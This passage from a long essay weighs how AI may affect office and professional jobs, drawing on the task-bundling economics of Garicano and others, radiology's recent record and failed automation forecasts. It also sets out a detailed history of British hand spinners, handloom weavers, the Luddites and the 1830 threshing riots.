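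This hope also depends on people still adding something to what AI can do alone. A firm will use AI to assist workers rather than replace them when a person with AI does better or cheaper work than AI alone, and that may become less common as AI improves. Taxes and regulation could lead firms to keep workers when the choice is close, but these measures would have to become stronger as AI's advantage grew.

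Acemoglu and Johnson fear software that directs every minute of the working day, and they point to employers who already use technology to make staff work harder. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, sees an old struggle in which bosses use new technology to deskill workers and weaken their position. Such interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often.

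Today's office workers in Britain and the United States can vote and join unions, which gives them a large advantage over the weavers. But those rights have not been enough to protect workers from recent automation. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected.

Frey puts more weight on new kinds of work. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that if people had only automated since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no vaccines, aeroplanes or computers. He also doubts that AI will raise productivity much. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, he argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, found him still sceptical in November. Slow productivity growth is bad for anyone AI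 displaces. If software replaces a clerk but saves the firm almost nothing, prices barely fall, and customers have little extra to spend on things that would employ the clerk elsewhere.

### Whether workers will resist

Frey (2019) argues in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* that the Luddites, who smashed textile machines between 1811 and 1816, were right to fight back because they were not going to benefit. Workers had also petitioned Parliament to stop the machines. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine breaking a capital offence. People who expect to lose from AI can now resist by voting instead of breaking machines, Frey argues. He worries that they might block the technology and give up its long-run benefits, so he wants governments to cushion the losses.

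As evidence, Frey cites his research with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, which found that Donald Trump improved most on Mitt Romney's result in places where firms had installed the most robots. Those places were also manufacturing regions with other grievances, so the pattern alone does not show that robots caused the shift in votes.

Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth studied England's Captain Swing riots, a wave of more than 3,000 incidents that began in 1830, when farm labourers in Kent destroyed a threshing machine. They found that parishes that had adopted the machines early were significantly more likely to riot, as Wyler (2026) recounts in *What history can teach us about AI backlash*. The effect was weaker where other jobs were available and stronger where enclosure of common land had already made labourers poor. This supports Frey's view that people resist machines when they have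 no alternatives.

Voth doubts that AI will provoke anything similar. He pointed out in May 2026 that mass job losses had not happened. He also argues that farm labourers in neighbouring parishes had the same skills and grievances, whereas an insurance clerk and a programmer have little in common. This argument is stronger for riots than for elections, since people can vote the same way without knowing one another or living in the same place. In the United States, 56 percent of people earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, according to IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026).

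Opponents of a technology have rarely stopped it for good. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* estimates that there were at most a few thousand active Luddites when textiles employed as many as a million people, and argues that most of the public preferred cheaper cloth. People who want cheaper legal advice may be just as unmoved by the troubles of junior lawyers. But lawyers, doctors and journalists have far more influence over politics and the press than croppers and weavers had, and even delaying AI would help them. If licensing rules or union contracts held it back for fifteen years, many of today's professionals would reach retirement before it displaced them.

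## The view that AI would be less destructive than past automation

Licensing rules are one of several reasons software that can do most of a job may not replace the person who holds it. Economists who think these reasons are strong enough to keep most office workers employed include David Autor, Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab, Peter McCrory of Anthropic, and Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whose book *Messy Jobs* (2026) makes the case most fully.

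Autor and Gimbel debated Korinek in The Wall Street Journal in June 2026. Autor said there that technology "automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work", according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* He does not expect human judgement, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value. Even if he is right, they could pay much less than they do now. Gimbel says in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that the pressing question is how painful the shock will be.

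Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Eight of them expected no net change in jobs, five expected a loss and two expected growth.

### Why a job is harder to automate than its tasks

Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, so AI's effect on a job depends on how much it costs the employer to separate the tasks AI does well from the rest. He calls a bundle weak if separation is cheap and strong if it is expensive.

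Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could easily search for flights and buy tickets without them. Employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remain plan complicated or luxurious trips. Average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano stresses how well the survivors have done, but the average may have risen partly because the worst-paid agents left. The occupation also lost about as large a share of its jobs as American coal mining did, though over a longer period.

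Accountants' tasks are harder to separate from one another. In 2013 Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that accounting would be automated at 94 percent. A decade later the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and government statisticians expected that number to grow by 5 percent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and auditing clerks fell by 6 percent. A clerk mostly records and reconciles transactions, whereas an accountant applies tax law to a particular client and signs an audit that banks rely on.

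Splitting a job between AI and people is expensive when nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A call about a small fault may reveal a much bigger problem with the account. Wu studied a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents, partly to notice what callers left unsaid. A manager there said that frequently switching between the two would cost too much.

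Suppose a call costs a firm £5 if a person takes it and 50p if an AI system does. The system answers every call first and passes on those it cannot settle. Each transfer adds £3, because the person taking over has to find out what has already happened. If the system passes on three-quarters of the calls, the average call costs 50p plus three-quarters of £8, or £6.50. It would be cheaper for the firm to have people take every call, even though AI could settle a quarter of them at a tenth of the price.

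In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) build this idea into a model of a job with two tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task, and employment falls if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the work but the worker still sells the whole service.

Liability also keeps a job's tasks together. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, the client and the regulator want someone to blame. Garicano extends this to managers, who settle disputes that no contract covers, such as which of two tradesmen gets access to a wall first. People accept these decisions partly because the manager can be sued or fired. He grants that AI could in principle acquire the same standing, but the courts, registries and licences that support human managers took centuries to build.

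This is a good reason to expect that some people will stay in charge, but it gives little indication of how many. One accountant can sign ten times as many audits if software prepares them. The person signing may also need less skill. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a case in which AI does several tasks in a row and the worker needs only enough skill to check the final result.

### What happens to the remaining work

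Economists describe production in which one weak part spoils the whole as "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break up in 1986. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes work with Avi Goldfarb that applies this idea to how people divide their time among tasks.

Suppose a lawyer's service is worth the quality of the document review multiplied by the quality of the strategy, and quality is proportional to the hours spent. Five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If software reviews the documents as well as the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on strategy, which gives 5 × 10 = 50. The lawyer's time is now twice as valuable because software does half the work. But clients might prefer the old quality at a lower price. Each case would then take only five hours of a lawyer's time, and the firm would need half as many lawyers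 unless it found more cases.

Pay also depends on which tasks disappear. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) focuses on expertise, which Autor (2024) says earns a premium only if it is necessary and scarce. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries, the exceptions and client problems remain. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest tasks instead, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise while pay falls. Autor and Thompson do not rule out human labour becoming obsolete.

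*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimates that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average, because their remaining tasks become more important. Junior staff may still suffer large losses. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle of tasks can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to supply it with work.

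Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. This is one man's judgement, with almost no data behind it, but he knows the work well. If he is right, the senior economists' jobs are strong bundles, but about 70 percent of the posts are unnecessary.

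### New demand and new occupations

Displaced workers need jobs elsewhere, and rising incomes have usually created them. Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* argues that people tend to want more as they become richer. Americans kept wanting more health care even as medicine added decades to their lives, and health spending rose from 5 percent of national output in 1960 to more than 17 percent.

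Some of the new jobs will be in occupations that do not exist yet. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Autor and his co-authors that most present employment in the United States is in job categories that did not exist in 1940. After 1980 the new work shifted from middle-skill to high-skill occupations. The growth of new job categories is strong evidence against the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work, but it is weaker evidence that displaced people recover, because eighty years is about twice as long as a career. A study of the postwar United States, reported by MIT News in May 2026, also found that new jobs tend to go to young, skilled workers, so a displaced 55-year-old bookkeeper is unlikely to be among the first hired.

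Autor also points out that everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born, and he expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs unless immigration changes greatly. A shrinking workforce would make job losses less harmful if firms cut staff by not replacing people who retire. But it will not keep labour scarce if AI adds enough to the supply of labour, as Korinek thinks it might.

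### Radiology since 2016

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are this school's favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down (*Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Chicago Booth Review, 2026).

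By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 percent more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

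Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* finds 32 percent fewer consultants than patients need. Three-quarters of departments use AI, but nearly three-quarters of those that use it to help interpret images say it has had no effect on their workload. Despite the shortage, 38 percent of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025 because money was tight.

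Better tools have not reduced the need for radiologists, for several reasons. Most tools look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. They can also create work. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that someone has to check which of the software's detections are real.

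Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took 36 percent of radiologists' time. That average includes people who mainly teach or carry out procedures, so AI could do more of the work of a radiologist who mostly reads scans. If the share were the same in Britain and AI took over all of the reading, each radiologist could do about 56 percent more work. Meeting patients' present needs would take 47 percent more work than radiologists do now, so the shortage would absorb nearly all of the gain if hospitals had the money to treat everyone. In an occupation with no shortage and no growth in demand, the same automation would eliminate 36 percent of the jobs.

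The law protects radiologists as well. The FDA holds software that works without a doctor to a much higher standard, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. An ageing population also needs more scans, and faster scanning has created demand before. When hospitals replaced film with digital systems in the early 2000s, radiologists became much more productive, and American use of imaging rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

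An experiment described in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) complicates this account. MIT researchers gave radiologists an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of them, but on average the radiologists did no better with it than without it. If doctors use such a tool poorly, patients might be better off when it reads some scans alone. In those cases, the doctor's role would depend more on regulation and insurance than on any advantage in skill.

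### Translation, copywriting and call centres

Copywriters have almost none of this protection. They need no licence, a dull advertisement rarely leads to a lawsuit, and the client can judge the work by reading it. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy, a journalist for decades, finds AI's writing formulaic but good enough for most purposes, and free or nearly free.

Translation is a more mixed case. A court may insist on a qualified translator because a mistake could send someone to prison, but anyone may translate a hotel's website. Many translators are freelancers who sell little besides the finished text, so a client can give that task to AI without reorganising anything. Cheaper translation will lead people to translate documents they would once have left alone, but this will not create jobs for translators if AI does the extra work too.

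Call centre agents have no licensing rules or ageing patients to protect their jobs, but they have some protection because callers' problems are hard to predict. How much protection this gives them depends on how serious mistakes are. In content moderation, a single error usually does the company little harm, and machines already make 94 percent of the decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. Works in Progress contrasts moderation with radiology and argues that many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs are more like radiology.

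Garicano estimates that only a few percent of jobs consist of clean tasks whose results are easy to check, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). He puts most careers in a "messy middle" where cognitive work is bundled with social or physical work. But he says that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, so these proportions are informed guesses.

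### What happens if AI becomes reliable

The main objection is that bundles stay together only while AI is bad at some of the tasks in them. In the call-centre example, suppose the AI system improves until it passes on only a quarter of the calls. Each of those calls still costs £8 on top of the AI's 50p, including £3 for the transfer. The average call then costs £2.50, half the £5 it costs to have people handle it from the start. The firm now spends £2 a call on human agents instead of £5, so it needs 60 percent fewer of them unless the number of calls rises.

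Garicano and his co-authors largely accept this logic. AI crosses what they call the autonomy threshold when it can do the work alone. Below that threshold, it helps people, as cruise control helps a driver. Garicano says that if coordination becomes easy, AI will take more tasks and leave jobs with so little in them that many people can do them, so they will pay badly. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how many jobs AI will cross the threshold in, and how soon.

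McCrory replies that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged". No job in the US Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Anthropic's model Claude, and people who know a field well get better results from it, as Lichtenberg reports. McCrory also finds no sign so far that exposed workers have become more likely to be unemployed. These findings are about the present, but an occupation can shrink drastically before all of its tasks are automated, as happened with travel agents. People's use of Claude may also lag behind what it can do.

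Garicano replies that authority does not come from intelligence, so a more capable AI still could not be fired or lose its reputation. But companies can assign liability by contract. Digital Diagnostics, which sells software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promises to compensate clinics for damage from its errors if the clinics follow the instructions. If more vendors do this, liability will protect fewer jobs.

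Customers may also want human work for its own sake. The economists Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel found that the premium people pay for owning something scarce falls by half when a machine made it. This preference could support artists and craft brewers, but few people care about exclusivity when they file an insurance claim.

### The record of failed forecasts

People have predicted mass unemployment from machines for centuries. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. A BBC programme warned in 1978 that microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Frey and Osborne's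 2013 study put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation within "a decade or two", but eleven years later the country had 22 million more jobs.

These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who goes straight from what a machine can do to how many people will lose their jobs, but they show little about a technology that can do a wider range of tasks. Simon was wrong because the machines could not do the work, so his failure doesn't show what would happen if they could. Microprocessors did take over many tasks, but unlike AI, they were mostly confined to ones that programmers could reduce to rules, which left office workers with plenty of other work.

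The forecasts also mostly concerned the total number of jobs, which can rise while many workers lose heavily, as happened in the British cotton industry between 1806 and 1820.

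## What happened to hand spinners and handloom weavers

Machines ended hand spinning before they ruined the handloom weavers. The spinners were a larger but less famous group, mostly women and children, who spun wool, flax or cotton on a wheel at home and fitted the work around housework and the farming year. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people spun by hand around 1770. That was 8 percent of the British population, and probably more people than worked in any other occupation except farming.

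Most of the fall in spinning time came early. By 1780 Samuel Crompton's spinning mule could spin 100 pounds of cotton in 2,000 hours, down from 50,000 by hand, and larger, powered mules later cut this to 300. Cotton was the easiest fibre to mechanise. Wool and flax followed, so the losses spread from village to village over about half a century.

### What spinners earned and lost

Merchants paid by the pound of yarn, so few records show what a spinner earned in a day. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, worked it out from the accounts of merchants, parishes, workhouses and spinning schools. One Essex merchant's cashbook lists payments to 69 spinners over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759. One of them, Widow Watson, delivered 63 pounds, or about two pounds a week. Historians had usually assumed a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider put normal output at about 2.5 pounds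 a week. Most merchants paid between 3 and 8 pence a pound, so even at 8 pence a spinner with normal output made only 3.3 pence a day over a six-day week.

If each spinner produced so little, the trade must have needed many of them. Humphries and Schneider estimate that there were 1.18 to 1.38 million spinners in the 1770s, while Schneider's later, deliberately cautious estimate is 700,000. The true number is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, but even the lowest estimate is almost three times the peak number of handloom weavers.

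The economic historian Robert Allen replied in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) that these records understate what a spinner could earn. Pupils at spinning schools were still learning to spin, and parishes gave work to people who could not support themselves. The merchants' accounts do not show how many hours anyone worked. Allen thinks a hardworking young woman could spin a pound a day and earn 8 pence, but that the typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time and so earned about 3.2 pence a day. He cites an 1899 American government study that tracked down people who had once worked by hand. Its figures imply that a pound of cotton yarn took 1.15 days to spin.

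The Essex spinners worked for an ordinary merchant and still averaged only 3.4 pounds of yarn a week, so charity cases cannot explain all of the low output, though part-time work could. The two sides mainly dispute whether high wages prompted the invention of spinning machines. They nearly agree on the harm to spinners. Both put a typical spinner's earnings at 3 to 4 pence a day, and Allen considers the loss of this income a major cause of rural poverty in the late eighteenth century.

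Whether a spinner could replace her lost income depended on what other work her village offered. Schneider compared two surveys. Around 1770 Arthur Young, who toured England writing about farming, reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 the government's Poor Law Commission received replies from 1,563 parishes, of which 34 percent had little or irregular work for women and 14 percent had none. In the places that appear in both surveys, women had work everywhere around 1770, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. By 1834 spinning had vanished from all of these places, and half had little or irregular work for women.

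More than sixty years separate the two surveys, and women's farm work may have shrunk for other reasons in the meantime. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning unprompted, and the new factories could not have made up for it. In 1851 less than 1 percent of the population worked in jobs that the machines had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning may have helped push women out of paid work altogether. Women's employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

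Historians overlooked much of this. Schneider and Vipond point to J. H. Clapham, who asserted in 1926, without giving evidence, that other rural work had replaced spinning and that only some widows and others who lived by spinning had suffered severely. The lack of employment statistics made such claims hard to check, and later debates about unemployment mostly concerned men.

### The boom in handloom weaving

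Machine spinning did create one large source of work, weaving the cheap yarn it produced. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and former spinners were among those who took it up.

*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) estimates weavers' weekly earnings from the price of a standard cotton cloth. It subtracts the cost of the yarn and the merchant's costs and income, then multiplies the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a week. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. From the late 1790s weavers earned more than labourers for about twenty years, and two or three times as much at the height of the boom. Allen treats the difference as a premium for weaving skill, which machine spinning had suddenly made scarce.

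### Falling pay in a growing trade

After the boom, handloom weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. The figures below are from the statistician George Wood's 1910 series, which Acemoglu and Johnson use.

| Year | Handloom weavers' average weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Weavers in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | few |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 75 pence | 240,000 | 56,000 |

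Between 1806 and 1830 handloom weavers' pay fell by 69 percent while their number rose by 30 percent. Merchants paid by the piece, so they could cut the rate without dismissing anyone. Judged by employment alone, the trade would have looked healthy until 1831, decades after most of the harm began. Freelance translators could suffer in the same way today, because their clients can lower the rate per word without anyone becoming unemployed.

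Weavers also had to work longer for their pay. By some accounts, they worked four days a week during the boom. By the 1830s, people believed weavers were working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

Weavers' expenses fell more slowly than their pay. A weaving family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 13½ in 1830. Over the same period, loom repairs, rent and similar costs fell only from 5¼ shillings a week to 4¼, so the amount left for food, clothing and everything else fell by 80 percent.

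A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825. The measure is crude because it averages the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that the money would buy, and potatoes dominate the average. Weavers were also petitioning for help at the time and had reason to exaggerate. But Acemoglu and Johnson find a similar fall using standard price indices, and observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

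### Why weavers stayed

Until 1815, a weaver who moved to a cotton factory would, on average, have taken a pay cut. Factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806, about half what weavers earned, and factory pay hardly changed. Weavers fell behind only after 1815, and by 1820 they earned 25 pence a week less than factory workers.

By then many weavers might have welcomed a factory job, but there were few. Cotton factories added 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, mostly in spinning, and owners preferred to hire women and children for much of the work. Enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming, and no other industry nearby was booming. The shortage of jobs would have kept most weavers at their looms even if they had not valued their independence.

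When the rate fell, a family of weavers could weave more cloth to pay its rent. But when thousands of families did this, they added to the supply of cloth and probably pushed the rate down further.

Handloom weavers finally left the trade in large numbers when factory work expanded. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 135,000 in 1839 and 53,000 in 1847, while factory employment in cotton rose from 187,000 to 277,000. These totals do not show how many of these weavers got factory jobs and how many retired or died.

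### How much of the fall the power loom caused

Handloom weavers' pay had already fallen by 59 percent in 1820, when Britain had too few power looms to replace most of them, although the power loom is the usual explanation for their poverty. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By Allen's figures, the power looms of about 1820 wove at roughly the speed of a good hand weaver, but a mill could run them for twelve to fourteen hours a day. If mills worked six days a week and a hand weaver worked 47½ hours, each power loom did the work of 1.5 to 1.8 weavers. All 14,150 looms could then replace between 21,000 and 25,000 people, or about a tenth of the handloom weavers. The share would be nearer a fifth if the average weaver produced only half as much as Allen's good one.

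The decline also began before machines could have caused it. The rate paid for weaving muslin in Bolton was falling soon after 1800, when people still wove almost all cotton by hand.

Even a few machines can drive down everyone's pay if owners can quickly build more, because merchants will not pay a hand weaver more than it costs to weave the cloth by machine. Allen calculates that the power loom of 1803, together with a machine that prepared the yarn, just about broke even at 35 shuttle crossings a minute, but only because hand weavers earned more than labourers. If they had earned a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to break even, a speed that Allen dates to 1822.

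Before about 1820, then, competition from mills could push weavers' pay down to a labourer's wage, but mills could not profitably undercut a weaver who accepted that wage. Yet in 1820 weavers were already earning much less than labourers. Allen's calculation covers only one kind of cloth, but it suggests that something besides the power loom was pushing pay down.

Weavers' pay probably fell partly because so many people joined the trade. Together, weavers earned about £184,000 a week in 1806 and £99,000 in 1820. If the total had stayed at £184,000, the 240,000 weavers working in 1820 would each have received 184 pence a week. On that simple assumption, the growth in numbers accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in average weekly pay from 240 to 99 pence. It accounts for more if the extra cloth lowered prices so much that merchants had less to pay weavers.

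The end of the war with France in 1815 probably made things worse for weavers. Soldiers came home looking for work, and weaving was easy to enter. The Colne family's weekly earnings fell at about that time, from 52 shillings in 1814 to 34 in 1815 and 24 in 1817. But that is one district, and the wage figures alone do not show how much of the fall was due to peace, crowding or fear of the new looms.

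The power loom is a much better explanation for what happened after 1820. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, and they were getting faster. They kept the weavers' pay from recovering and then eliminated the trade.

### A premium that was bound to end

How much the weavers lost depends on whether their pay during the boom counts as normal. A builder's labourer earned about 27 pence a day in the 1820s, or roughly 160 pence for a six-day week. The first 80 pence of the fall in weavers' weekly pay therefore brought them down to a labourer's wage, and the next 61 pence put them below it.

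The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the loss in years of pay. If a weaver's weekly pay fell in a straight line from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and then to 75 in 1830, the weaver lost about ten and a half years of 1806 pay, before discounting, compared with earning 240 pence throughout. Compared with earning a labourer's 160 pence, and counting only the years below it, the loss was just under four years of 1806 pay. The smaller figure is a better measure of the trade's overall loss from machines and crowding, since weavers could not have kept earning more than labourers while anyone could learn to weave. But a family that had taken on rent and raised children on 240 pence a week still had to cope with the whole fall in pay.

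Allen argues that the premium also helped bring about the power loom. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, began work on one in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without making it profitable. William Horrocks succeeded in 1803, even though his machine was slow, because the weavers it replaced were so expensive.

Allen's best evidence comes from the linen industry in Ulster. Its manufacturers could have used power looms with only small changes, but a man's labour cost about a shilling a day, and they kept using handlooms through the 1840s. They switched in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages. This is good evidence that wages affect when firms adopt a machine, but weaker evidence about why people invent one, since Cartwright started work on his power loom more than a decade before the weavers' best years.

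On this account, machine spinning first raised the weavers' pay, then drew tens of thousands of people into the trade and made it worthwhile to replace them. Rising pay in a job is therefore weak evidence that the job is safe when neighbouring tasks have just become cheap. Radiologists' pay has risen partly for other reasons, but the rise alone should not reassure them much.

### Who bore the costs

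Women bore most of the loss in spinning and adult men bore most of it in weaving, although weavers' wives and children also worked at the looms and shared the family's poverty. The new jobs at power looms went largely to women and young people. In the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver. Allen puts a power-loom weaver's wage at 11 shillings a week in 1818. The average handloom weaver earned just over 8 shillings in 1820, so a weaver's daughter could earn more in a mill than her father did at home.

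Records of the weavers' ages are too sparse to show directly how older and younger workers fared. A later case suggests that people already in a trade did badly even where new jobs were plentiful. When British bootmaking mechanised, it lost about 150,000 jobs and gained about 142,000, but Vipond found that the existing bootmakers did not move into the new jobs.

Handloom weavers were concentrated in Lancashire, where factories eventually offered work to some of them or their children, but spinners lived all over the country. The blanket makers of Witney, in Oxfordshire, used about 7,000 packs of wool a year, which Allen estimates would have employed about 16,800 spinners in the Cotswold villages. When machines took over this work, few of these women had a cotton mill or a weaving boom nearby. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett blamed machinery for much of the misery he saw there.

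Families in the same village could also fare differently. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, a 2023 working paper, concludes that the effect of the end of hand spinning on a family's income probably depended on who was in the household and what other work was available locally.

### The Luddites

Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines. The attacks stopped in the cotton districts after 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought they stopped because growing trade soon employed the workers the machines had displaced.

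The Luddites came from several trades. Yorkshire croppers attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth, Lancashire weavers attacked power looms, and Nottinghamshire knitters broke stocking frames. The stocking frame had existed for more than two centuries, so the knitters can hardly have been objecting to a new invention. Alessandro Nuvolari argues that machine breakers mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that devalued their skills and required factory discipline, not simply to stop invention. Schneider and Vipond find his argument persuasive, and the knitters' choice of target fits it.

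The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues argue that historians have greatly exaggerated how much fear of machines contributed to the Luddite attacks and the Captain Swing riots of 1830. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018) quotes and disputes this view. The argument has some merit for the Lancashire weavers, since few of them can have lost work to power looms when the whole country had only 2,400 in 1813, but it is less convincing for the riots of 1830.

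### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Farm labourers did it by hand through the winter, and the work could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for farm advertisements, which often listed equipment. They found 549 advertisements that mentioned the machines, from 466 parishes. They added machines recorded in farming surveys and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

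Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without. Caprettini and Voth found about 0.35 more incidents for each machine, compared with an average of 0.31 incidents per parish, after adjusting for population density, the share of people in farming, distance from the first riot and other differences. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6 percent against 5.5 percent, while summer unemployment was about the same, as one would expect if the machines were taking winter work.

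The comparison could still be misleading. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and some places may have had both machines and riots for an unrelated reason. To address this, Caprettini and Voth used the amount of heavy clay in each parish's soil, which helps to predict where farmers grew wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. If clay affected riots only through the machines, then the machines caused the difference in riots.

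This method gives about 6.5 extra incidents per machine, nearly twenty times the simpler estimate. It is hard to believe that one machine had so large an effect. Part of the gap probably exists because most machines were never advertised, so each one in the data stands for several. Soil may also have affected labourers' lives in other ways. But the 2018 version of the research reached the same conclusion using different predictors: how suitable the land was for wheat and whether water power was available. A causal link is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

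The riots were concentrated in the south and east of England, where many villages had also lost hand spinning. Spinning and threshing had both helped families through the months when farms needed few people. Some households may have lost the wife's spinning and then the husband's threshing within a generation.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth find some evidence that machines provoked less unrest where parishes gave more generous poor relief. The riots slowed the spread of the machines, because farmers in places that had seen unrest avoided installing new ones afterwards.

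## Whether other workers and later generations gained

While handloom weavers' pay collapsed, most other British workers did not clearly gain from the new machines for decades. Historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. They still disagree about whether workers' share of income fell and whether machines were to blame.

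### The case for a pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reported that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

Allen thinks most of the early gain went to the owners of capital. Machines needed mills, and workers who moved to the towns needed homes. Extra labour could rarely replace this capital, so capital became scarce and profits rose. Because workers saved almost nothing, further investment had to come from profits and rents. By the middle of the century owners had invested enough for wages to rise with output. On this account the pause in wage growth was close to unavoidable, because higher wages would have meant less investment. That part of the argument is weaker today, when many workers save through pensions and firms can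 borrow from abroad.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output and found a much smaller gap. From 1770 to 1820, real earnings rose by only 11.6 percent, mainly because output per worker rose by only 15.9 percent. The gap widened after 1820, and by 1840 earnings were 27 percent above their 1770 level, while output per worker was 44 percent above it.

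Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. In Allen's figures, it fell from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 44.4 percent in 1860, but in Crafts's, it rose to about 60 percent.

### Why the price index matters

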